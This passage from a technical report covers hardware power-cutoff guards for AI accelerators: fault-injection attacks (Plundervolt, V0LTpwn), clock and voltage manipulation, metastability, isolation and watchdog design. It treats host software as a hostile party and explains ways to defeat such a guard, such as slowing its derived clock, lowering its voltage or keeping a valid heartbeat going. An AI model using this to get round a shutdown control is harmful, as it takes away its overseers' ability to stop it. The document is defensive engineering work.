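The attacks defeated TrustZone, which isolates secrets from the operating system. Ordinary and protected code took turns on the same processor cores and used the same clock and voltage controls, and the hardware did not reject unsafe combinations of frequency and voltage. The team extracted a cryptographic key from TrustZone and loaded their own code into it. When loading the code, they got the fault they wanted about once in 65 attempts. TrustZone's access rules worked as designed, but the circuits that carried them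 out no longer computed correctly.

The manufacturers reproduced the fault within three weeks and began work on mitigations. Tang and colleagues thought a single, simple fix was unlikely. Hard limits in the regulators would help, but engineers learn a chip's true limits only by testing it after manufacture, and those limits vary even between chips from the same wafer. Separate regulators for protected code would also help, but switching regulators whenever a core changes modes adds a lot of overhead. A guard on its own chip never changes modes, so it can have a separate regulator without that overhead.

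In 2019, two teams independently disturbed code inside SGX through an undocumented Intel interface that let enthusiasts adjust the processor's voltage while the machine was running. Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues described their attack in *V0LTpwn*, and Murdock, Oswald and colleagues described theirs in *Plundervolt*. Both attacks needed full control of the operating system, which SGX is supposed to withstand, but no physical access. Many people had thought desktop and server processors were safer, and *V0LTpwn* lists the reasons: these processors traditionally hid their regulators from the operating system, managed power less aggressively and had extensive error detection.

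Plundervolt defeated SGX's memory protection, which encrypts data leaving the processor and checks it for changes on return. The faults occurred inside the processor, before the results reached memory, so SGX encrypted and authenticated wrong results. Murdock and colleagues could make multiplications fail but not additions, probably because multiplication has a longer path through the gates, which makes the timing condition harder to meet. They recovered cryptographic keys and made correctly written programs access the wrong memory.

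V0LTpwn evaded Intel's machine-check system, which monitors a processor for hardware errors and tries to correct or report them. Kenjar and colleagues found a range of voltages in which instructions produced wrong results without crashing the machine. All the cores shared one voltage supply, so lowering the victim's voltage also lowered the attacker's, which made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

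Intel (2019) rated the flaw as high severity and listed the affected processors as the sixth to tenth Core generations and some Xeon server chips. Intel's firmware update disabled the voltage interface, and its update to the processor's internal code let remote users check that the interface was off before trusting the machine. Murdock and colleagues recommended disabling the interface but warned that this might not address the root cause, because other power or clock controls could be exploited in the same way.

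An Intel support page, last reviewed in May 2026, still describes this as a vulnerability only where SGX is enabled. This makes sense for an ordinary computer, where software that already has full control gains little by causing faults. Safety logic on the host's chip would be an exception because, like SGX, it has to withstand software that controls everything else.

### A software defence and a hardware sensor

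Disabling the interface annoyed people who had used it to keep their laptops cool, and some online guides recommended undoing the update. *Minefield* (Kogler, Gruss and Schwarz, 2022) proposes leaving the voltage adjustable and detecting the faults instead.

Kogler and colleagues' compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, inserts extra multiplications throughout the protected program as traps. Multiplication is especially prone to faults, and the correct results are known in advance, so a wrong result reveals a fault. The method relies on the attacker being unable to target a specific instruction precisely. The researchers measured at least 57.8 microseconds between voltage changes, and a processor executes tens of thousands of instructions in that time, so a fault is likely to hit a trap before it does damage.

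With three traps for every four ordinary instructions, Minefield stopped 99% of the known attacks. It added 148.4% to the protected program's running time but did not affect the rest of the machine. A program that merely stops when it detects an attack can be attacked again when it restarts. The guard's manual reset prevents such repeated attempts.

Minefield cannot protect an FPGA directly, because pure logic has no instructions to place traps between. A closer equivalent is the sensor Intel introduced with its 12th-generation Core processors, which monitors the delay of a test circuit and signals an error when the delay grows too long. Intel calls calibration the most crucial part, because a sensor that is too sensitive raises false alarms during normal voltage dips. The guard could use a chain of gates slightly slower than its timer's carry and trip whenever a signal reached the end of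 the chain late. The chain would usually fail before the timer did, though a brief dip could still disrupt the timer without the chain detecting it.

### AI accelerators

AI accelerators commonly let software control their clocks. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD let users choose a frequency within the normal operating range, and the hardware then adjusts the voltage to match. This should prevent most timing errors, because software cannot choose the two independently. It does not protect a timer that runs on the accelerator's clock, because software can slow that clock without leaving the permitted range. A frequency change can take tens of milliseconds on a graphics processor and reportedly under one millisecond on Huawei's Ascend chips, but an attacker who only wants to lengthen a timeout does not need the change to be fast.

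According to the same paper, users cannot adjust the voltage directly without voiding the warranty. But Omidi and colleagues used a popular overclocking program to lower the voltage of an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, by about a fifth without changing the frequency. At that voltage, they ran a billion repeated multiplications. Nearly all the resulting errors were in the less significant digits, and a trained neural network was almost as accurate as before. The team also used the errors during training to make image classifiers harder to fool, while cutting power by 34 to 39%.

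Their result is weak evidence about safety logic, which lacks a neural network's tolerance for small errors. A network spreads its work over many numbers, so slight errors in some of them rarely matter, but one wrong bit disables the guard's timer.

The host can also disturb a shared supply without controlling its regulator. Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) showed in *Bit2Watt* that unprivileged GPU programs can make power draw rise and fall more than 6,000 times a second. They studied data centres and local grids, and their most severe results come from simulations, but a circuit on the same supply is exposed to the same swings. The problem is more direct inside an FPGA that several customers share. *FLARE* (2025) describes earlier attacks in which one customer's circuit drew enough power to lower the voltage and cause faults in a neighbour's circuit. Putting safety logic on an FPGA that the host also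 uses would therefore be a mistake, even if no wire connected the two circuits.

None of these experiments attacked a safety circuit on an AI accelerator, but the underlying weakness remains current. MITRE's *Weaknesses in the 2025 CWE Most Important Hardware Weaknesses List* includes poorly restricted software control of power and clocks, as well as inadequate protection against voltage and clock disturbances.

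### What a separate oscillator removes

An oscillator wired directly to the guard's FPGA prevents host software from slowing, stopping or speeding up the guard's clock, provided the host cannot configure the oscillator or any multiplier between it and the logic.

A fixed clock does not remove the third harm, low voltage. In the earlier example, the timer failed at 0.8 volts with its clock steady at 50 MHz. A slow fixed clock allows a wider margin, and *Chypnosis* (2025) found on a real FPGA that higher frequencies failed first as the voltage fell. If the guard's slowest path took 5 nanoseconds instead of 14, it would keep working down to about 0.57 volts by the same formula, but a host that controls the supply can lower the voltage further.

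If the guard's oscillator runs from a supply that the host controls, software may be able to reduce its power until it stops, while the FPGA, on another supply line, continues to hold the relay closed. This is the same failure as a stopped host clock. The oscillator and the FPGA therefore both need a supply that the host cannot adjust.

The guard needs a voltage regulator with a fixed output and no data connection to the host. Murdock and colleagues note that the link carrying voltage commands to the regulators on Intel boards appears to have no authentication, so the guard's regulator should not be on it. If the regulator shares the accelerator's incoming power, it also has to absorb the dips that the accelerator's load causes. A complete loss of power is safe, but there is a range of low voltages where the FPGA can still drive the relay but no longer computes reliably. The guard therefore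 also needs a voltage monitor that cuts the relay's current before the supply falls that far.

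## How does a separate clock isolate the logic, and how do signals cross between clocks?

The guard has its own oscillator and power supply, so it advances one step every 20 nanoseconds regardless of what the host does. The host still controls when its heartbeat signal changes, and it can send a pulse early, late or not at all. But the guard's flip-flops sample that signal only at the guard's own clock edges, 50 million times a second, even if the host sends a billion pulses a second.

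The guard's clock and the host's clock have no fixed relationship, so a heartbeat will eventually change at one of the guard's clock edges and may cause metastability, in which a flip-flop's output sits temporarily between 0 and 1. The proof that a trip lasts until reset does not cover such values, so a badly handled heartbeat wire could undermine that guarantee even if nobody changes the guard's clock or voltage.

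### Independent and derived clocks

An FPGA's clock can depend on the host's even when the FPGA generates it internally. Many FPGAs contain phase-locked loops, which adjust an internal oscillator to keep it in step with a reference signal. Suppose the guard's loop doubled a 25 MHz reference from the host's board. If the host lowered the reference by 10%, the guard's clock would fall from 50 MHz to 45 MHz, and its 100-millisecond timeout would grow to about 111 milliseconds. If the reference stopped, the loop's output might drift or stop too, depending on the loop's design.

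A simple test of whether the guard's clock is independent is to disconnect every wire from the host and measure the clock's frequency. If the frequency changes, the clock depended on the host. The test does not detect an oscillator that the host can reprogram and then leave running, so a reviewer also has to check the oscillator's control pins.

A loop fed by the guard's own crystal is acceptable. The NRC notes that such a loop needs time to lock onto its reference after power-up and recommends that the logic monitor the signal that shows when it has locked. The guard avoids the issue by running directly from its 50 MHz crystal.

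Derived clocks do make the timing of transfers easier to check. *A Comprehensive Approach to Modeling, Characterizing and Optimizing for Metastability in FPGAs* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2010) explains that design tools can check transfers between related clocks, but not unrelated ones, because the relative timing of related clocks' edges is predictable. *Metastability and Synchronizers*, a tutorial by Ginosar (2011), describes fast crossing circuits for clocks in a known ratio such as 5:6, where simple logic can predict which edges will fall dangerously close together. In the guard, that prediction would rely on a frequency the host can change.

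Two crystals with the same rated frequency still make unrelated clocks. If two 50 MHz crystals differ by 20 parts per million, their edges slide past each other 1,000 times a second. Semiat and Ginosar (2003), in *Timing Measurements of Synchronization Circuits*, deliberately used this effect to measure metastability. They clocked a programmable chip from generators running at 25.175 and 25.2 MHz, so the edges coincided 25,000 times a second and metastability occurred often enough to measure.

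### What happens inside the flip-flop

A flip-flop stores its bit in a loop of two NOT gates, each feeding the other. When one output is high, the other is low, and the loop holds that state. The loop also has a balance point, with both outputs near half the supply voltage. Ginosar compares it to a golf ball resting on a hump between two hollows. The slightest disturbance sends the ball down one side or the other, and nobody can predict which.

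An input that changes at the clock edge can leave the loop close to this point. There the gates act as amplifiers, so any small voltage difference between the two outputs grows exponentially:

V(t) = V₀ · exp(t/τ)

V₀ is the initial difference and τ is a time constant, roughly the capacitance the gates must charge divided by their gain. In one of Ginosar's simulations, the difference starts at a millionth of a volt and must reach about a tenth of a volt before the flip-flop behaves like a digital circuit again. Growing by that factor of 100,000 takes 11.5 time constants.

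A flip-flop takes longer to settle when the starting difference is smaller. The settling time has no fixed limit, but long delays are very rare. The probability that the flip-flop has not settled after time t is exp(−t/τ), which falls by a factor of about 2.7 with every additional τ.

The usual symptom is an output that looks normal but changes late. It seldom appears to hover at half voltage, because the gates that follow push it towards 0 or 1. If one part of the circuit reads the output before the change and another reads it after, one acts on a 0 and the other on a 1.

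### How often a synchroniser fails

The standard remedy is a synchroniser, a chain of flip-flops that gives the signal time to settle. The first takes in the outside signal, and the second takes in the first one's output one clock period later. The chain fails if the first flip-flop becomes metastable and is still undecided when the second one reads it. Multiplying how often the first event happens by the probability of the second gives the failure rate, and the inverse is the mean time between failures:

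MTBF = exp(t/τ) / (T_w · f_clock · f_data)

Here t is the time available for settling, and τ is the time constant of the flip-flop. T_w is the width of the window around a clock edge in which a change can cause metastability. f_clock is the frequency of the receiving clock, and f_data is the number of times the incoming signal changes per second.

The NRC's guidance lists mean times for one older Xilinx FPGA, the XC2VP4:

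| Settling time | Mean time between occurrences |
|---|---|
| 1.0 ns | 1 microsecond |
| 1.8 ns | 1 day |
| 2.1 ns | 1 year |
| 2.4 ns | 1,000 years |
| 2.7 ns | 1,000,000 years |

The guidance does not give T_w or either frequency, but dividing one row by another cancels all three. Between 2.1 and 2.4 nanoseconds, the mean time grows by a factor of 1,000, so exp(0.3/τ) = 1,000 and τ = 0.3 / 6.91, or about 0.043 nanoseconds. The last row gives the same value.

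The guard's clock period is 20 nanoseconds. If we allow 2 nanoseconds for the first flip-flop's output delay, the wire and the second flip-flop's setup time, 18 remain for settling. That is 15.3 nanoseconds more than in the table's last row, or 51 more steps of 0.3 nanoseconds. Each step multiplies the mean time by 1,000, which brings it to 10^159 years.

That number is only a rough estimate. The table's rows don't lie on one exact curve. The step from 1.0 to 1.8 nanoseconds gives a τ of 0.032 nanoseconds, and the step from 1.8 to 2.1 gives 0.051. With a τ of 0.051, the guard's figure falls to about 10^137 years. The calculation also extrapolates to nearly seven times the longest settling time in a short table. It still shows that metastability in a correct synchroniser would be a very unlikely cause of failure in a circuit this slow, compared with other faults.

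Semiat and Ginosar reached the same conclusion using a chip and clock closer to the guard's. They measured a τ of 0.12 to 0.13 nanoseconds, about three times the value in the NRC's table, and calculated 10^122 years for two flip-flops at 25 MHz.

Such calculations have to extrapolate, because failures can be measured only where they are frequent. Chen and colleagues at the FPGA maker Altera built a test circuit that read the same flip-flop output at two slightly different times and counted the disagreements over one minute. They repeated the test at several clock frequencies and obtained τ from the slope of the results. Nine copies of the circuit on one chip gave very different error counts but similar slopes. In *Variability of Multistage Synchronizers* (2014), Beer, Cox and colleagues note that engineers can usually measure only the first stage of a chain, because failures in later stages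 are too rare to wait for. They also criticise formulas that treat all the flip-flops in a chain as identical, since manufacturing variation gives each its own τ.

The time constant also depends on voltage and temperature. Chen and colleagues measured a longer τ at lower supply voltages, and Ginosar warns that low voltage or extreme temperatures can lengthen it by several orders of magnitude. In one of his examples, with a 1 GHz clock and a τ of 0.1 nanoseconds, the formula gives a failure every couple of minutes for a chain of two flip-flops, about once a month for three, and less than once in 1,000 years for four. The company Blendics says in its slides that designers can no longer rely on the old rule that two flip-flops are almost always enough, because modern chips have faster clocks, lower voltages and many more crossings.

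### Can the host cause metastability on purpose?

The formula treats signals as arriving at random times, but hostile software could choose when they arrive. The host directly controls only one of the formula's five quantities, however, which is f_data.

A normal heartbeat signal rises and falls ten times a second, so it changes 20 times a second. With a T_w of 50 picoseconds, a typical value for chips of the early 2000s, the guard's first flip-flop would enter metastability about once every 20 seconds. If the host changed the signal 50 million times a second, the flip-flop would enter metastability 125,000 times a second. The mean time between failures would shrink by a factor of 2.5 million, losing only six of its more than one hundred zeros.

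The host might also learn exactly when the guard's clock edges fall, perhaps from a signal the guard sends back, and time its signal changes to match them. If it could place every change within a one-picosecond window around the critical instant, failures would be 20,000 times as frequent as with random timing.

The guard's synchroniser would become unreliable only if τ grew. At 50 million changes a second, and with T_w unchanged, a τ of 0.62 nanoseconds would produce one failure a year. This is 14 times the value in the NRC's table, but according to Ginosar, a low enough supply voltage could produce it. The voltage monitor that cuts the relay's current therefore protects the synchroniser as well as the timer.

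### One bit: two flip-flops

Two flip-flops are enough for a single slow signal such as the heartbeat. If the input changes close to a clock edge, the first flip-flop may catch the change or miss it, and a metastable value may settle either way. The second flip-flop still shows the new value one or two edges after the change, provided the input stays steady long enough. A heartbeat can therefore reach the guard up to 40 nanoseconds late, which is negligible in a timeout of 100 milliseconds. The proof that a trip lasts until reset already covers every possible sequence of heartbeats, so the uncertain delay doesn't weaken it.

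This simple circuit is easy to get wrong, and *Fourteen Ways to Fool Your Synchronizer* (Ginosar, 2003) collects examples from real chip projects. Some designers leave out the second flip-flop to save a clock cycle. Others keep it but take a signal from between the two. The most common mistake is omitting the synchroniser entirely, sometimes because the designer has heard of failure times of 10^100 years and concludes that there is nothing to worry about, although those figures apply only to circuits that have a synchroniser.

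Splitting a signal before it has settled is equally dangerous. In an example from Ginosar's tutorial, a spacecraft's power supply burned out on the ground after the spacecraft had passed a year of tests. Two parallel synchronisers had received the same input, but one settled to 1 and the other to 0. This mismatch put the control logic into a state that switched on too many units at once.

The guard stores its trip in three flip-flops and takes a majority vote. It could contain the same mistake if a designer extended this idea by feeding the raw heartbeat into three flip-flops. If one holds 0, one holds 1 and the third has not settled, the output of the vote is unsettled too. The heartbeat has to pass through a single synchroniser before it branches.

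The output of a group of gates can flicker briefly while its inputs settle, and a receiver on another clock may catch the flicker. Faris (2008), in *Clock domain crossing*, advises sending the signal from a flip-flop, whose output changes cleanly.

Design tools can also damage a correct synchroniser. They may duplicate one of its flip-flops, move logic between the two, or place them far apart, so that wire delay leaves less time for the signal to settle. Chen and colleagues changed Altera's software to recognise synchronisers and keep their flip-flops close together. Across a set of industrial designs, this increased the mean time between failures by an average factor of 268,000.

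### Short pulses: stretching and its limits

Two flip-flops cannot catch a pulse that begins and ends between two clock edges. A pulse of one nanosecond has about a one in 20 chance of overlapping an edge of the guard's clock. The sender therefore has to hold the pulse for longer than one period of the receiving clock, with some margin. A heartbeat that the host holds for a microsecond spans 50 of the guard's clock edges.

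The sender counts the pulse's length in its own clock cycles, so the pulse gets shorter when that clock speeds up. A pulse of 20 cycles lasts 95 nanoseconds on an accelerator running at 210 MHz but only 14 nanoseconds at 1,410 MHz, which is too short for the guard to catch reliably.

Ginosar describes a chip that lost data passing between two clocks. A processor running at up to 100 MHz sent data to a 55 MHz modem, which needed up to four of its own cycles, or 73 nanoseconds, to take in each item. The designer made the processor wait nine cycles, which was 90 nanoseconds at full speed. A later version ran the processor at 200 MHz, so nine cycles took only 45 nanoseconds and the transfer failed. Even the original version sometimes lost data, because the modem could be busy when the next item arrived.

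A missed pulse in the guard's heartbeat can only cause an unnecessary trip, but missing a pulse that orders a shutdown would be dangerous. A shutdown order should therefore be a steady level.

### Why the bits of a number cannot cross separately

The power reading has 12 bits, and it would seem natural to give each bit its own pair of flip-flops. Suppose the sensor reports whole watts, the limit is 700, and the reading rises from 511 to 512. In binary this changes ten bits at once:

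| | Binary | Watts |
|---|---|---|
| Old reading | 000111111111 | 511 |
| New reading | 001000000000 | 512 |
| Bit worth 512 arrives one edge early | 001111111111 | 1,023 |
| Bit worth 512 arrives one edge late | 000000000000 | 0 |

Every flip-flop worked correctly and every bit settled to a valid value, but the bits came from two different readings and together formed a number the sensor never sent, either 1,023 or 0. One false 1,023 is enough to trip the guard and shut down an accelerator that was drawing little more than 500 watts.

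The opposite error can hide an overload. If the power jumps from 512 to 1,024 watts, the mixture may read 0. The guard trips on any single high reading, so the false 0 delays the trip by only one clock edge. But if the guard required, say, three high readings in a row to avoid false alarms, a false 0 would restart the count.

Even without metastability, the logic can capture a mixture of old and new bits. If the wires from the sensor differ in delay by one nanosecond, about one change in 20 will straddle a clock edge. Ginosar calls this arrangement a recipe for certain disaster and estimates that a 32-bit version, with a 200 MHz clock and new data every 1,000 cycles, risks an error every 16 microseconds.

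### Request and acknowledgement

The solution is to synchronise one control signal and leave the data alone. If the sensor has its own clock, a transfer could go as follows:

1. The sensor puts a reading on the 12 wires, holds it there and raises a request signal.
2. The guard passes the request through two flip-flops. By the time the request emerges, the reading has been steady for long enough, and the guard stores all 12 bits at one clock edge.
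3. The guard raises an acknowledgement, which the sensor passes through two flip-flops on its own clock.
4. The sensor lowers the request, the guard lowers the acknowledgement, and the next transfer can begin.

This works at any pair of clock speeds, because neither side counts the other's cycles. The designer must still make sure that the data wires are not much slower than the request wire.

ZipCPU's *Moving values and strobes cross clock domains* (2020), an article on a digital design blog, gives a faster version. The sender copies the data into a separate register before sending the request, so it can continue other work. It flips the request between 0 and 1 to signal each new item, and the receiver detects the flip by comparing the request with its previous value. The request and acknowledgement therefore don't have to return to 0 after every transfer.

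If one side of a handshake stops responding, the other may wait forever. If the sensor stopped after reporting 400 watts, the guard would keep comparing 400 with the limit while the real power rose. The guard should therefore treat a reading older than a few milliseconds as a fault and trip. Its safety checks should also never wait for an acknowledgement from the host, because hostile software could withhold it.

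The guard could avoid this crossing by supplying the sensor's clock. The reading would then change at a known time relative to the guard's clock edges, so ordinary timing checks would apply.

### Queues and Gray code

A handshake takes several cycles of both clocks for each item, which is too slow for a continuous stream. The usual alternative is an asynchronous queue, a small memory that the sender fills on its clock and the receiver empties on its own. Each side keeps a counter that points to its next slot. To tell whether the queue is full or empty, each side needs the other's counter, so these multi-bit counters must cross between clocks.

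Gray code makes this safe by ordering the binary patterns so that only one bit changes at each step. Going from 7 to 8 changes all four bits in ordinary binary (0111 to 1000) but only one in Gray code (0100 to 1100). A receiver that reads the counter during the change gets either 7 or 8, so at worst it detects a new item slightly late. The method would not help with the power reading, which can jump from 400 to 900 in one step and change several bits even in Gray code.

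A queue that is too small overflows if the sender stays ahead of the receiver for too long, and Ginosar mentions FPGAs that failed in use for this reason. The control logic is also hard to get right. ZipCPU's *Crossing clock domains with an Asynchronous FIFO* (2018) recounts how its writer studied a well-known design by the engineer Cliff Cummings and was not convinced that it could never overflow, run empty or mishandle a reset. He and Cummings agreed that the design was an ideal candidate for formal proof.

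The guard's safety checks need only the latest power reading, so they don't need a queue. If readings arrived every millisecond and 16 were waiting in a queue, the guard would act on information 16 milliseconds old. A queue makes more sense for sending records to the second chip that handles logs.

### Leaving reset

When the guard powers up, a reset signal forces all its flip-flops into a known state. The reset can take effect at any moment and needs no clock. Ending it is risky because a flip-flop released too close to a clock edge can become metastable, and some flip-flops may start one edge before others.

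Suppose the guard stores "starting" as 01 and "running" as 10, and moves from one to the other at the first edge after reset. If the left flip-flop has left reset but the right one hasn't, the result is 11, the unused pattern. The guard goes from this pattern to "tripped", so the mistake causes only a failed start.

The solution is to start the reset immediately but pass its release through two flip-flops, so that every part of the circuit leaves reset just after a clock edge. One version in the NRC's guidance requires the release to reach all the flip-flops within half a clock period of one another, which is 10 nanoseconds for the guard. An FPGA's dedicated reset wiring easily meets this limit.

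The guard's reset button needs different treatment because it feeds the logic as an ordinary input. Its signal goes through two flip-flops. It also goes through a filter because mechanical contacts bounce and can produce many pulses from one press.

### Checking the crossings

Ordinary simulation often misses these errors because simulated flip-flops always settle immediately. Ginosar observes that timing tools warn about every signal that crosses between clocks, and that designers get so many warnings that they ignore them all. Specialised tools now list each crossing and check it against known safe patterns.

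Another method replaces each synchroniser in the simulation with a delay that varies at random by one clock cycle. With n synchronisers, each change can produce 2^n combinations of delays, which is only eight for the guard's three crossings (heartbeat, reset button and sensor request). This method tests whether the rest of the circuit tolerates the uncertain delays. As Ginosar notes, it would not have saved the spacecraft, because the designers had connected the synchronisers incorrectly.

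### Would logic without a clock be safer?

Some circuits have no clock. Each stage signals the next when its result is ready, much like the request and acknowledgement described above. This is appealing for safety logic because an attacker has no clock to stop or speed up. If the voltage falls, the gates slow down, and a well-designed clockless circuit runs more slowly to match.

The NRC nevertheless advises designers to use clocked logic as far as possible. Clockless designs are prone to brief false outputs, and related signals in them tend to arrive at different times. Designers generally cannot specify or check this timing with FPGA tools. The NRC allows exceptions, such as when omitting the clock makes complete testing possible, provided the designer filters the outputs or passes them through flip-flops. Ginosar likewise says that engineers rarely use clockless design and that common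 tools hardly support it.

A clockless circuit often needs an element that decides which of two signals arrived first. Semiat and Ginosar built one from an FPGA's lookup tables and never saw it fail, but they warned that this construction could not guarantee a correct decision. A guarantee would require specially designed gates, which an FPGA's buyer cannot add.

The guard also has to measure 100 milliseconds. Without an oscillator, it would have to time this interval with a charging capacitor or a long chain of gates, whose delays vary with temperature and voltage much more than a crystal's frequency does.

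A clockless path could still supplement the clocked one. The power comparison has no memory, so its result could cut the relay's current directly as well as passing through the flip-flops. An overload would then open the relay even if the guard's clock had stopped, provided the sensor worked without that clock. False outputs lasting a few nanoseconds would not move the relay, which takes milliseconds to respond. The relay might close again once the power fell, so this path cannot replace the recorded trip.

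### Electrical isolation and one-way links

A separate oscillator keeps the host from controlling the guard's timing, but the heartbeat wire still connects the two boards electrically. A fault that put 12 volts on that wire could destroy the FPGA. The boards also need a common ground, the conductor that both treat as zero volts. An accelerator using 700 watts at 12 volts draws 58 amperes. If this current returns through a shared conductor with 0.005 ohms of resistance, it shifts the ground by 0.29 volts, which could distort the power reading or the heartbeat.

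Semiat and Ginosar found that noise can enter a chip even through a signal that its circuit doesn't use. When they switched on a second clock, connected to the chip but not used in the test, the variation in a flip-flop's output delay rose from 10 to 150 picoseconds. The added variation is harmless at 50 MHz, but it is a good reason to keep the host's clock off the guard's board.

An optocoupler removes the electrical connection between the host and the guard. It contains a small light on the host's side and a light detector on the guard's side, with an insulating gap between them. The heartbeat crosses the gap as light, so no current flows between the boards and they need no common ground. If the light fails, the heartbeat stops and the guard trips. The relay also isolates the output, because its coil moves the contacts by magnetism. The power sensor needs isolation too, and one way to isolate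 it is to measure the magnetic field around the supply cable.

The NRC recommends keeping analogue and digital circuits apart on the guard's own board, with separate supplies and with grounds that meet at a single point. This protects the sensor's small voltages from the noise of switching gates, but it does not isolate the guard from the host.

An optocoupler does not synchronize the heartbeat to the guard's clock. The heartbeat still changes at times set by the host, so it still needs two flip-flops on the guard's side. Electrical isolation alone also does not control which way information flows, since two optocouplers facing opposite ways form a two-way channel. A one-way link has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so software at the receiving end cannot send anything back.

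| Threat | Separate oscillator | Optocouplers | One-way link out to the log chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host changes the speed of the guard's clock | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Electrical fault on the host's board damages the guard | No effect | Prevent it, within their voltage rating | No effect on the host's wires |
| Intruder on the log chip sends data to the guard | No effect | No effect | Prevents it |
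| Host sends a forged heartbeat | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A one-way link also rules out a handshake, because the acknowledgement has no path back. The guard has to hold each log entry long enough for the log chip to read it, and perhaps send it several times. Some entries may still be lost, but the guard can trip without waiting for the log chip.

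## How does a watchdog with its own clock force a shutdown?

After the heartbeat passes through its two flip-flops, the guard's watchdog timer accepts or rejects it. This watchdog is the simplest kind, and stricter designs catch more failures.

### Timeout, window and challenge

A simple watchdog sets only a latest time for each heartbeat. If the guard's threshold is 5,050,000 clock edges, the guard trips 101 milliseconds after the last heartbeat. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* explains that a timeout catches a program stuck in a loop or an interrupt routine that doesn't return in time. It doesn't catch a program that finishes too early. If a fault makes the host skip half its work, the heartbeat arrives after 50 milliseconds and resets the timer as usual.

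A windowed watchdog also sets an earliest time for each heartbeat. The guard could accept heartbeats only between 90 and 101 milliseconds after the previous one. This takes one more comparison, with a count of 4,500,000. The guard would trip on an early heartbeat or a flood of them, but it would still miss a program that runs its steps in the wrong order and takes the usual time. Analog Devices suggests catching this by having each routine add its own marker to a list. The program sends the heartbeat only if the list is correct.

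The third design makes the host answer a challenge. In Analog Devices' MAX42500 chip, the challenge is an eight-bit number. The host reads it, calculates the next number and returns the result within the time window. To calculate it, the host shifts every bit one place to the left and fills the gap on the right with a 1 if an odd number of the fourth, fifth, sixth and eighth bits from the right were 1 before the shift, otherwise with a 0. For the challenge 10110000, three of those bits are 1, so the answer is 01100001.

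A challenge that requires a calculation can detect a host that can no longer calculate but still emits regular pulses, perhaps from a hardware timer that kept running after the program stopped. It doesn't detect faults in parts of the host that the calculation doesn't use.

None of the three designs detects hostile software that keeps the heartbeat going. Such software can easily answer even a challenge. The MAX42500's rule is public and produces only 255 different numbers before it repeats, so a small table can hold every answer. A secret key would keep outsiders from answering, but software with full control of the host can use the host's key. A correct answer therefore proves that the host is active and can calculate, but not that it is behaving well.

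### What IEC 61508 allows designers to claim

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. It rates checks by their diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that they detect, and equates low, medium and high coverage with 60%, 90% and 99%. Table A.10 in its second part sets the most that a designer may claim for each kind of watchdog:

| Watchdog | Maximum coverage | Dangerous failures missed, per 1,000 |
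|---|---|---|
| Separate time base, no window | Low | 400 |
| Separate time base with a window | Medium | 100 |
| Timing and sequence checks combined | High | 10 |

A watchdog with a separate time base doesn't count the processor's own clock. The table doesn't list challenges, which require the host to calculate something. Analog Devices argues that this calculation means challenges can cover more than a sequence check, but adds that only fault insertion testing can validate such a claim. In these tests, engineers deliberately introduce faults and count how many the watchdog detects.

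The standard's seventh part, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), lists watchdogs among the measures against random hardware failures. The 99% figure therefore applies to faults such as worn parts and flipped bits. A program that deliberately sends a valid heartbeat isn't a random failure, and the watchdog's coverage against it may be zero.

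### Common causes inside one chip

The same document stresses that the program has to trigger the watchdog at the right points. EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware* describes a throttle controller that did not. A routine driven by a regular timer interrupt was enough to keep the watchdog from resetting the processor, whether or not the controller's other tasks were still running. If that routine failed too, an overloaded processor could go on malfunctioning for up to 1.5 seconds before the reset. EDN argues that every active task should have to check in. It also points out that a single task handled all five of the controller's fail-safe modes, so all five could be lost if that task stopped.

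An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) also describes a safeguard on a second processor, which compared the brake signals. About 200 milliseconds after the driver pressed or released the brake pedal, it would have detected that the task had died and forced the throttle to idle. This safeguard, on a separate processor, was the one that might have worked, though it depended on the driver moving the pedal, and the writer had not seen Toyota's source code.

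Most microcontrollers have a built-in watchdog. Analog Devices warns against relying on it alone, because a defect in the chip can disable both the program and the watchdog, which is a common-cause failure. The two share a chip and a power supply, and often a clock. IEC 61508 lists a faulty processor clock among the faults a watchdog should detect, but a watchdog that runs on the same clock cannot detect that the clock has stopped. On many chips, software can also lengthen the timeout or switch the watchdog off. The guard avoids all of these problems because it is on a separate board with its own power supply and oscillator.

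### From the last heartbeat to lost power

Suppose the host crashes immediately after sending a heartbeat. The time until the accelerator loses power has five parts:

| Step | Time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Synchroniser | up to 40 nanoseconds | under 0.0001% |
| Timeout | 101 milliseconds | 90% |
| Logic | 60 nanoseconds | under 0.0001% |
| Relay opening | 10 milliseconds | 9% |
| Stored energy | 1 millisecond | 1% |
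| Total | 112 milliseconds | |

The relay and stored-energy figures are assumptions, which a designer would replace with values from data sheets. Many relays release in less than ten milliseconds, but the diode that usually protects the driving circuit from the coil's voltage spike also delays the release. At 12 volts, 10,000 microfarads of capacitors on the accelerator's board store 0.72 joules (half the capacitance times the voltage squared), which would supply 700 watts for about a millisecond. If the relay were on the mains side of the power supply, the supply's capacitors could keep the accelerator running for many milliseconds more.

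The timeout accounts for most of the shutdown delay, so a faster FPGA would make no useful difference. A more frequent heartbeat would shorten the delay because it allows a shorter timeout. With a pulse every 10 milliseconds and a timeout of 11 milliseconds, the total delay falls to 22 milliseconds, almost half of which comes from the relay. Replacing the relay with a transistor switch could cut that share to microseconds, but power transistors often fail by conducting permanently, which would leave the power on when the watchdog tries to cut it.

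If the host crashes just before its next heartbeat is due, the power is off about 12 milliseconds later. A trip on the power limit takes about as long, because it involves no timeout, only a fresh reading, the logic and the relay.

The timeout also has to allow for delays that aren't faults. The host's operating system may be busy when a heartbeat is due, so the guard's threshold includes one millisecond of slack. Less slack would save little time and cause more false trips.

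### Drift and expiring permissions

An ordinary crystal oscillator may run 50 parts per million fast or slow, an error of 5 microseconds over 100 milliseconds. Even if the host's clock is off by the same amount in the other direction, the two differ by only 10 microseconds, a hundredth of the slack.

The error matters more over long periods. Suppose the guard keeps the relay closed only while it has an unexpired permission that the operators must renew. Over a year, an error of 50 millionths amounts to 1,578 seconds, or about 26 minutes. Counting the year at 50 MHz would take 51 flip-flops.

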